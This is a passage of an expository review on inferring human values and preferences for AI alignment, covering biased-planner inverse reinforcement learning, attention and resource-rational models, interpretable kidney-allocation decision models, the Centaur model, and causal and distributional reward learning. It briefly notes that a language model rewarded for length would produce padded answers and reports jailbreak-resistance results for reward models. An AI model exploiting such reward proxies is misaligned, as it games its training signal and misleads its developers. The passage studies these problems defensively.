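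In the third experiment, 50 people saw the same walker eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the detour. Under the noisily rational model with b = 1, choosing doughnuts two times out of three implies that she values them ln 2, or about 0.7, more than the café. The program instead gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, since someone who wanted doughnuts would have had little reason to take the detour. Of the judges, 54% said she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split, but that would still be hard to reconcile with the rule that people value most what they choose most often.

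The walker in these experiments was imaginary and had no real preferences to recover, so the experiments can test only whether the program's inferences seem sensible to people, not whether they are true. Evans and colleagues call for more realistic settings and for a better standard than human judgement.

### When the right bias still leaves the wrong values

Even an AI that assumes exactly the right bias may not be able to work out what a person would want without that bias. Skalse and Abate use the example of a woman who can buy a gym membership (reward -1), exercise (-16) and then enjoy the benefits (30), or go home at any point before exercising (0). She multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + d). Before buying, she values the plan at -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so she would rather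 go home.

If she is naive, she buys the membership and never exercises. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a resolute planner, who buys the membership and exercises as she originally planned. The same values and discounting thus lead to three different courses of action.

Now suppose the AI knows that she is naive. A second woman might enjoy owning a membership (+1), mildly dislike exercise (-1) and get nothing from it afterwards (0). Like the first woman, she values buying the membership at 1 more than going home and, once she has it, values exercising at 1 less than going home. A noisily rational chooser responds only to these differences, so the probability of each action is the same for both women. Without discounting, the first would gain 13 from buying the membership and exercising, while the second would do best to buy it and go home.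 An AI that wanted to help by correcting for impatience would have to get the first woman to exercise and leave the second alone, but it could not tell them apart however much of their behavior it observed.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises for naive, sophisticated and resolute planners in nearly all environments. Even unlimited data don't determine the reward function well enough to predict what the person would do if their discount function gave the next step a different weight.

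Such reversals can also be explained without hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models a person as a compromise between two systems, each with its own rewards and discount rate. Both systems affect choices about the near future, but only the patient one affects choices about the distant future. In that model, Alice's doughnut may give her impatient system a real reward. The AI's designers then have to decide whether that reward counts as one of her values.

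### Treating thought as a cost

The program includes impatience and false beliefs because the modellers thought of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of biases reflects the current state of psychology, and that an AI will make wrong inferences if an important one is missing. If the AI instead learns biases from behaviour with no restriction on what they can be, it can explain any behaviour with almost any values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend restricting the biases by assuming resource rationality, the view that people use their limited time and mental effort well. On this view, many apparent errors result from not thinking longer.

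*Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the resource-rational strategy as the one that does best, among those a person's brain can carry out, once the cost of thinking has been subtracted:

expected value of a strategy = expected utility of the result - cost of the time and effort it takes

For example, suppose discovering that a cake contains sugar would raise the dieter's utility by 5, and the effort of reading the label would lower it by 1. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of sugar, reading the label gains her only 0.5 on average, before counting the effort, so she doesn't read it. She should read it if she thinks the chance is above 20%. The resource-rational model predicts when she will ignore labels, whereas a list of biases might only include "ignores labels". An AI that uses the model and sees her ignore a label can therefore infer that she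 thought sugar was unlikely or didn't much mind it.

The same idea applies to longer trains of thought. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain that a modeller can treat each bit of thinking as an action that takes time or effort, and acting on the result as the last step. They describe a study in which people chose between three snacks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the model, each moment of looking gives a noisy reading of how good a snack is. The best strategy is to look longer at the snacks that seem better, because those matter most to the final choice, and people did look longer at them.

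An AI can also infer how much thinking a person does. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model a person as someone who runs a step-by-step planning procedure and stops when her thinking budget runs out. In this model, a weak chess player stops calculating too soon, so she makes mistakes in positions that require looking many moves ahead, whereas the noisily rational model would treat her as a strong player who makes random slips. Jacob and colleagues inferred budgets together with goals while inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring what people meant from what they said, and predicting chess moves. Their model matched or beat the noisily rational one, and the inferred budgets correlated with players' skill.

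Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this restriction may reduce the number of explanations that fit the same behaviour. It also gives an AI a reason to give more weight to choices a person has thought about for longer. But how much the restriction rules out depends on the modeller's evidence about effort. Suppose the dieter ignores the label even when she thinks there is a 90% chance of sugar. Reading it would gain her 4.5, but a modeller can still call her rational by setting the effort of reading at 5. To rule this out, the modeller needs a separate measure of effort, such as how long people take or where they look.

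### Drivers who do not notice the ice

People ration their attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model a driver who decides which objects to notice and then plans as if the others did not exist. The model applies a penalty of 1 unit for each object she notices, and she tends to choose the set of objects that leads to the best drive after that penalty. Habits also affect her choice. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice everywhere, while someone from southern California may overlook it.

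Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits in a simple grid world, then tried to recover each driver's habits from 125 drives. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a parked car lost 100 and hitting a traffic cone lost 10. Ice carried no penalty but made the car slip sideways 40% of the time. The team recovered the habits for ice and cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately.

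The rewards explain why. If a driver would hit a parked car unless she noticed it, noticing it gains her a net reward of at least 99. Her habit can add or subtract at most 50, so she notices the car whatever her habit is, and her driving reveals little about it. Noticing a cone gains her only 9, so a strong habit of ignoring cones changes what she does. An AI can therefore learn most about a person's inattention when the rewards at stake are small.

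They also tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain inattention as an unusual preference. They simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to overlook ice, and fitted a model that assumed she saw everything but might get a bonus for driving on ice. Even with the noise and the discount rate adjusted to fit, the model's drives were more erratic than hers and sometimes failed to reach the goal. She had crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed only the first, probably because a driver who enjoys ice still allows for slipping, unlike one who hasn't noticed it.

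Finally, they simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes from a dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover how the drivers' attention to a vehicle depended on its direction and how close it was to a collision.

However, Banerjee and colleagues simulated all these drivers with the same model they then used to analyse them. The tests show that the method can find a driver's habits if she plans as the model assumes, but nobody has yet shown that real drivers do. The method was also given the true reward function, which an AI learning someone's values would have to infer along with the habits. It was given a list of possible habits too, and the simulated drivers never changed what they were attending to during a drive.

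### Differences that evaluators miss

People who compare two answers from a language model also have limited attention. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle error might win half its comparisons against a correct one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases.

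To separate them, Xing writes the log odds of choosing A over B, which is the logarithm of P/(1 - P), as

log odds = h + a × (R(A) - R(B))

where R is the score that a careful evaluator would give, a is the attention paid to this particular comparison, and h is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. As with b in the dieter's case, the votes fix only the product of attention and the gap, so with h = 0 a gap of 4 seen with attention of 0.1 looks the same as a gap of 0.4 seen with full attention of 1.

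Low attention also makes votes much less informative. Xing shows that when attention, a, is low, the number of votes needed to find out which answer is better grows at least as fast as 1/a², so halving attention roughly quadruples that minimum.

If attention varies between comparisons, a reward model can even rank answers wrongly when most evaluators prefer the better answer in every pair. Suppose careful evaluation would give answers A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's fault is obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of these comparisons gives scores of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C so often, even though most evaluators prefer A to B. A language model trained on these scores would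 learn to produce answers like B.

An analyst can measure the inconsistency in such data. In any Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log odds of A over C. Here they add up to 2.4, but the log odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for similar inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single set of scores was correct and any inconsistency came from chance. The difference is small, though one that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008), and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also have causes other than inattention, because the votes combine many people and many questions.

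Xing suggests recording how long evaluators take to decide. In an earlier experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times gave information about the size of the gap that single choices did not. But in that task the hard comparisons were the close ones. An evaluator who overlooks a subtle error in a fluent answer might decide quickly, and her response time would then make a hidden difference look obvious. Testing the idea would require answers with deliberately planted errors.

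### Computing costs and missing biases

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour takes a lot of computation when the model of planning is more realistic. Evans and colleagues used a grid of possible values for each input and worked through the combinations exactly. With ten values for each of five inputs, there would be 100,000 combinations, each with its own planning problem, and a sixth input would make it a million. Banerjee and colleagues avoided most of this work in the Waymo scenes by using a pretrained driving network and letting each simulated driver notice only one other vehicle. With 15 vehicles in a scene, this leaves 15 possibilities instead of 2^15 = 32,768. However, the one-vehicle limit doesn't fit situations such as merging onto a motorway, where a real driver has to watch both the car ahead and the car behind.

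A program can't learn a person's way of deciding if it can't represent it, even on a faster computer. Researchers can have a computer learn decision rules from many recorded choices instead of writing them by hand, but every program still limits which rules it can represent. *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models* (orthonormal, 2017), a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple mind whose decision rule most such programs would miss. The mind has three rankings of outcomes and takes an action if at least two of them rank it first. Otherwise it picks at random.

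Suppose the rankings are X over Y over Z, Y over Z over X, and Z over X over Y. This person always chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, because two of the three rankings favor each of those choices. The noisily rational model fits her best by giving all three outcomes the same utility, so it predicts that she is equally likely to choose either outcome in any pair, although her choices never vary. orthonormal proposes a modest test for value learning: if all three rankings put one outcome above another, the AI should not bring about the worse one when it could have brought about the better. orthonormal adds that a human brain is more complicated than this toy model.

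## Do inspectable models predict choices as well as opaque ones?

Asking people how they decide can show which decision rules a program should be able to represent. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The interviewees repeatedly chose between two imaginary patients and explained their choices. The patients differed in features such as years of life they would gain, number of dependents and time on the waiting list.

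Many of the explanations did not fit a weighted sum. Half of the interviewees used thresholds or other nonlinear scales for a feature. Three considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many. One of these three said the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent, and did not want to weigh one case against the other. Another interviewee compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Two cared about child dependents only when the children were likely to be young. When Keswani and colleagues showed the interviewees five possible strategies, many said giving each feature a weight came closest to what they had done, but they could only say which weights were larger.

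### A rule for each feature

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-stage model that learns such rules from a person's choices. First, each feature has an editing rule that turns its value into points. The rule might ignore the feature, count only whether it passes a threshold, or give less credit for each extra unit. It can also depend on another feature, so that years of life count for more when a patient has no dependents. Then a combining rule adds up each patient's points and turns the difference between two patients' totals into the probability of choosing one over the other, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula.

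Suppose patient A has two dependents and would gain one decade of life, while patient B has one dependent and would gain two decades. A woman who treats dependents as none or any gives 2.5 points for having any dependents and 1 point for each decade:

A: 2.5 + 1 = 3.5

B: 2.5 + 2 = 4.5

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27

She therefore gives the kidney to B 73% of the time. A linear model that adds 2.5 points for each dependent would give A 5 + 1 = 6 points and B 4.5, so it would predict that she picks A 82% of the time.

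Cousins and colleagues derive the two stages from assumptions about the probabilities of a person's choices. They assume that the order in which she sees the two patients makes no difference. They also assume that how often she picks A over B and B over C determines how often she picks A over C. A more technical assumption is that for every patient and every probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient over whom she would pick the first with that probability. Together these assumptions imply that each patient has a single score and that the probability of picking one patient over another depends only on the difference between their scores.

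The score can be split into separate features by assuming that the effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone. The score is then a sum with one editing rule per feature. A weaker version of the assumption requires this only while certain other features stay fixed and allows the editing rules to depend on those features.

Some simple ways of choosing violate these assumptions. Suppose a man compares two patients by counting the features on which each does better. If three patients rate (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) on three features, he picks the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each time by two features to one. No model that gives each patient a single score can represent this cycle. Orthonormal's mind with three rankings produces the same kind of cycle.

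### Accuracy on kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data that Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had collected for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. The first study had 15 participants and described each patient by four features: dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. The second had 40 participants and five features. After removing repeated pairs and sessions with failed attention checks, Cousins and colleagues had about 383 choices per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of the choices for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this with 20 random splits. They did the same for five simulated decision-makers, each with 1,000 choices.

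| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |

The two-stage model predicted these people's choices at least as well as the opaque models. But the linear model did nearly as well, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that people used thresholds. The comparison also favored simple models, because a neural network had only about 270 training choices per person in the first study and 230 in the second, and networks usually need far more.

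People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. Boerstler and colleagues found that many participants gave different answers to the same pair at different times, especially when they found the choice hard. If someone picks patient A four times out of five, a model that uses only the patients' features can be right at most 80% of the time on that pair.

The two-stage model's advantage is that an overseer can read more from it about how a person decides. For one participant in the first study, the fitted rules gave most weight to dependents and drinking and almost none to past crimes. Going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. The linear model also identified the two important features and the unimportant one, but it could not represent the other two patterns. It predicted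 this participant's choices with 76% accuracy, compared with 78% for the two-stage model, a difference of about two choices out of a typical participant's 115 test choices.

Nobody knows whether this participant really decided in that way, but Cousins and colleagues knew how their simulated decision-makers chose because they had written the rules. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, to each patient with dependents, and to each who had waited more than six years, then added random noise to the difference in points. The fitted editing rules showed both thresholds, which were hard to see in the linear model or the decision tree. The editing-rule model also outperformed the linear model and the neural network on every simulated decision-maker except the one that counted the features favouring each patient, a method that can produce circular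 preferences.

### Predicting choices at a larger scale

With much more data, opaque models have done better. In an early large-scale study, published in *Science* in 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues examined choices between pairs of gambles. Cousins and colleagues write that the team used neural networks to implement and test existing theories of choice. This approach can show which theory fits people best, but it does not provide a way to learn one individual's rule.

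In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a single model on 160 psychological experiments. They rewrote the experiments as text to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then further trained Llama 3.1, an open 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, to predict each person's next choice from the instructions and that person's earlier choices.

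Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants who were not in its training data. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person actually chose. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the actual choice. Existing psychological models of the individual tasks averaged 0.56, or 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared.

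Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. In one, people chose repeatedly between three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options or more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur gave the actual choice a typical probability of 66%, while the specialised model gave it 38%, not much better than the 33% from guessing.

An opaque model may predict choices better only because nobody has found the right inspectable model yet. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for one. In the experiment they examined, people chose between two products, each rated positive or negative by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable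 expert. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5.

The team then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. When the team replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two heuristics, the score fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and a person could still read the rule. This is a single experiment with fewer than 100 participants, and the team revised the rule after seeing where it failed, so testing it on new participants would be fairer. But the result suggests that an opaque model can help researchers find what an inspectable one is missing.

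### Does Centaur capture how people think?

Critics accept that Centaur predicts behaviour well but dispute how much this reveals about the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that it models behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism. They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-standing computer models of the mind with fixed mechanisms for memory and learning. These theories rule out some behaviour, such as memories of events becoming easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it, so its success is weaker evidence of how human memory works. Bowers and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, though they consider Psych-101 a valuable resource.

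Other critics doubt that Centaur responds to the task at all. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the questions with the instruction "Please choose option A". A model that understood this would choose A every time. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the results suggested Centaur had instead learned patterns in the answers. Ding compared it to a student who learns tricks for guessing exam answers. A high score on new participants won't expose such tricks if they work on both the training and test questions.

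This test doesn't show that Centaur predicts badly in ordinary experiments, where participants never receive such an instruction. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) notes that a simulator of behaviour need not explain the mechanism behind it, since AlphaFold predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold. But the paper concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants, because a simulator has to reproduce known effects and work beyond known experiments.

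Binz and colleagues also offered evidence that Centaur's internal activity helps predict brain activity, and does so better than Llama's. A 2026 follow-up, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, replies that neural networks differ fundamentally from brains, and that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can receive the same score if we judge them only by their outputs.

### The same choices for different reasons

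The same problem affects models that people can read. Keswani and colleagues write that "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". Of the two earlier rules for dependents, one gives a patient 2.5 points for having any dependents and the other gives 2.5 points for each. If patients can have zero, one or two dependents and gain one, two or three decades, there are 81 possible pairs. If the woman always picks the patient with more points, the two rules lead to opposite choices in only 6 of these pairs. In another 6, the patients tie under the first rule but not under the second.

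All 12 of these pairs set a patient with one dependent against a patient with two. If the training data contain no such pair, both rules fit the data perfectly. An AI that adopted the second rule would give a kidney to a parent of two over a parent of one whose life the kidney would extend by a decade, and the woman would reject that choice.

In the interviews, two people also gave the kidney to the same patient for different reasons. One did so because that patient had waited longer, and the other because the patient had a dependent who would benefit from ten more years with a parent. If the other patient had waited longer, the first interviewee would probably have switched, while the second's reason would still have applied. An AI could tell these two reasons apart by asking both people about that case.

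Sometimes two different rules pick the same product in every possible comparison. Suppose a shopper follows the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently and ignores the rest. A weighted sum that gives the four experts weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, from most to least reliable, always picks the same product, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. A weighted sum can also match a mixture of heuristics like the one Binz and colleagues found. Suppose the mixture gives a product 1 point for each positive rating, plus 1.5 points if the most reliable expert who distinguishes the products favors it. Weights of 4, 2.3, 1.2 and 1 then always pick the same product as the mixture. Binz and colleagues took their result as evidence that people combine heuristics and do not add up weighted ratings, but which product people pick is not enough to show that. How often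 they pick it might help, since the two rules can imply different probabilities when choices are noisy.

Eye tracking, which was used in the snack study that Ho and Griffiths described, could help tell such rules apart. The shopper who follows one expert can stop reading as soon as she reaches a rating that distinguishes the products, whereas someone who adds up all the ratings has to read every one.

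Response times are another clue to how someone decides, because people tend to take longer over close decisions. If the woman considers only whether a patient has any dependents, she should take about as long to choose between a childless patient and a parent of two as between a childless patient and a parent of one. If she counts each dependent, she should choose faster when the parent has two. But predicting response times well doesn't prove that a model has the right process. Binz and colleagues used models' uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly four million response times. Centaur's uncertainty explained 58% of the variation, compared with only 38% for the specialised psychological models, although Centaur has no stated account of how people decide.

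Asking people for their reasons is more direct, but their answers can be incomplete or change. Keswani and colleagues found that many interviewees mixed up how they had chosen with how they thought a hospital should choose, and the interviews could not reveal considerations people left unspoken. While explaining themselves, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. An AI that recorded only the first statement would have missed a feature this person went on to use. Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short interviews to the usual surveys, so a model can draw on both the choices and the reasoning behind them.

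## What does a causal model of preferences add to a statistical one?

A rater's reasons matter most when a reward model can predict her choices from a feature she doesn't care about. Suppose she compares 1,000 pairs of answers from a language model, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and always picks the correct one. Correct answers often need more explanation, so the correct answer is longer in 950 of the pairs. The rule "prefer the longer answer" therefore predicts 95% of her choices. If someone then pads or trims the answers so that a coin toss decides which is longer, the rule predicts only about 50% of her choices, because length never affected them.

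The rule "prefer the correct answer" would predict all 1,000 choices, but a network may be unable to apply it, because checking facts is harder than counting words. Suppose the network can tell which answer is correct in only 90% of pairs, however long the answers are. Length is then the more reliable clue, so the network makes fewer errors by following length when the two clues point to different answers. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't change which clue is more reliable.

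A statistical model estimates which answers tend to win among pairs like the recorded ones. A causal model also estimates which answer would win if someone changed one feature and kept the rest the same. Developers need the second estimate because reinforcement learning changes the answers a language model gives. A language model trained on the rule that longer answers win would produce longer and longer answers that the rater liked no better.

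### Treating comparisons as experiments

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison like a case in a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each possible prompt and pair of answers has a potential outcome, the choice the rater would make if she saw them. The data contain only her choices for the pairs she saw, so a reward model has to predict the rest.

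Three assumptions make this inference possible. Consistency means that the recorded choice is the potential outcome for the texts she saw. Unconfoundedness means that which texts a person sees is unrelated to how she would judge them. Positivity means that every prompt and pair of answers has some chance of appearing. If all three hold, then for a prompt x and answers A and B,

P(A would win if people were shown x, A and B) = P(A wins in the records with x, A and B)

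The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the difference between the two answers' rewards.

Positivity can't hold in practice for whole texts, because there are far too many and most appear once or never. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace the texts with latent features, which are unlabeled properties such as correctness, length and tone. In their causal graph, arrows run from the prompt and the answer to the features, from the features to a reward, and from the two answers' rewards to the choice. If the features include everything that affects the reward, only combinations of features have to appear in the data. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of answer and 64 ordered pairs of kinds, however many texts people write. A reward model can then judge a new answer from old answers with the same features.

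The model also needs features of the prompt. A good summary is usually shorter than a good story, so the same change in length can improve one answer and make another worse. If the prompt only added a fixed amount to the reward of every answer, that amount would cancel out in each comparison and the model could ignore the prompt.

Some combinations of features are rare, such as answers that are both complete and brief. In the rater's 1,000 pairs, only the 50 in which the correct answer was shorter can show whether she cares about length or correctness. If the correct answer were never shorter, no number of these pairs could separate the two.

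Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of such correlations with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and instruction-following. A computer picked the winner of each pair by weighting truthfulness at 1/4 and instruction-following at 3/4. They then trained reward models on the texts and the winners, without the scores. They used four training sets of 15,000 pairs, each with a different correlation between the two features.

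| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Only the conflicting pairs, where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, show which feature counts for more. If the differences in the two scores follow a bell curve, conflicts make up half of all pairs when the differences are uncorrelated, about 30% at a correlation of 0.6, and 14% at 0.9.

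Correlation explains only part of the gap between the two columns. Even when the features were uncorrelated in training, accuracy was almost 5 points lower on conflicting pairs, probably because the two differences partly cancel, which makes the choice closer. The correlation accounts for the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have seen a fall of less than 2 points. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation between the features is 0.63.

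### When users write their own prompts

Many developers collect preferences from users who type a question, read two answers and pick one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this can violate unconfoundedness, because the same trait can affect both what people ask and what they like. Their example is medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers.

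Suppose half of the users are experts. They prefer the technical answer 80% of the time, while other users prefer it 20% of the time, whatever the question. If experts write 90% of the questions about drug interactions, users will prefer the technical answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of those comparisons. If the developers had assigned the questions to users at random, the figure would have been 50%. Expertise is a confounder here because it affects both which questions users ask and which answers they choose. A reward model trained without information about users' expertise would learn to favor technical answers about drug interactions, even when a worried patient asks about her tablets.

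Developers can adjust for a confounder by estimating preferences separately for each group. But they must know which group each person belongs to, and each group must judge every kind of text. If no patient rates answers about drug interactions, developers cannot tell from the data which of those answers patients would prefer.

To test how much this overlap matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF. In this dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and the two groups saw different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective, such as which of two answers to a harmful request was more helpful. With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control how often the type of prompt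 matched the rater's objective in 30,000 training comparisons.

They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the rater's objective. The basic model took it as an additional input. The two-headed model computed one set of features from the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the objective from those features, and training penalised features that made guessing easy. The table shows accuracy on new pairs in which the prompt and objective did not match.

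| Matching pairs in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When every training pair matched, all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched test pairs, and the adversarial model did worst. It had the highest accuracy of the three on matching test pairs, 68.4%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure. Replacing a tenth of the matching training pairs with mismatched ones raised its accuracy on mismatched test pairs by more than 5 points. The better model designs helped only when the data contained some overlap.

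Developers could have trouble repeating even this improvement, because they often don't know a user's objective. The adversarial method also discards features that reveal the type of prompt, which is risky because people may have good reasons to judge replies to harmful and harmless requests differently.

### Averages that hide disagreement

Assigning questions to raters at random removes the confounding, but the raters still differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the rater's instructions or a lapse of attention.

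They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. The average change is 0.8 × (-1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so mentioning it is better on average. But if everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives it a score of ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39 relative to the answer that doesn't, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

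If the poorer students gained only 2 units, every vote would be the same, but the average would be -0.4 and leaving the grant out would be better. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct if the hidden context acts as the same kind of random noise on every option, which it doesn't do in the Pell Grant example.

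The Bradley-Terry model instead recovers a ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This explains why, in the earlier case, the model scored answer B higher even though evaluators preferred A to B. B won 64% of its comparisons on average, and A won 60%. Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, so a rater who understood the system could shift the scores toward the result she wanted.

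Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where raters' choices conflict. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for both halves together. The method had therefore detected, without being given this information, that the combined data mixed two objectives.

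They also used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their method did so for 32% when it used the middle of each range, but for only 13% when it used the bottom. This version's accuracy at picking helpful answers was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious rule of using the bottom of the range, which penalises any answer that some raters might strongly dislike. In the college chatbot example, the same rule could penalise answers about the Pell Grant.

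A wide range doesn't explain the disagreement either, because it could mean that rich and poor students want different things or that one group of raters keeps changing its mind. To decide whether to give different people different answers, the developers would need to include income in the graph as a cause of the choice.

### Asking raters for their reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting short explanations along with choices, because an explanation can identify the feature that mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that does this for robots.

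In one test, a simulated robot arm has to pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training data, so a reward model could fit the choices using either size or colour. Each choice therefore comes with a reason, "the cube is larger".

ReCouPLe describes each attempt with a list of numbers and turns the reason into a direction in the same space. It then splits the description into a part along that direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and both parts contribute to the reward. Suppose two numbers describe each attempt, the reason points along the first, and the reward is their sum. If the preferred attempt is (3, 1) and the other is (1, 4), their rewards are 4 and 5, so the wrong attempt scores higher. Ordinary training could fix this by changing either number. ReCouPLe trains the first number alone, here 3 against 1, to account for the choice, and pushes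 the second numbers, 1 and 4, towards each other. Colour can then affect the comparison less. A looser version only pushes the difference between the first numbers to exceed the difference between the second.

Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. A model that learned from camera images without reasons ranked the two attempts correctly in 17% of cases, because it had learned to prefer red. The stricter version of ReCouPLe was right in 71% of cases. When they trained on four tasks, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, accuracy on the same test was 53% without reasons and 96% with ReCouPLe. So varied training data helped even without reasons, as the positivity assumption would suggest.

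How the model uses a reason also matters. In the two-task version of the image test, a simpler method added to the ordinary training by teaching the model to score the preferred attempt higher along the reason's direction, but it didn't limit the remainder and reached only 29%. Reasons can help even when only some choices have them. In a version of the cube test without images, ReCouPLe reached 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, while a model without reasons reached 54%.

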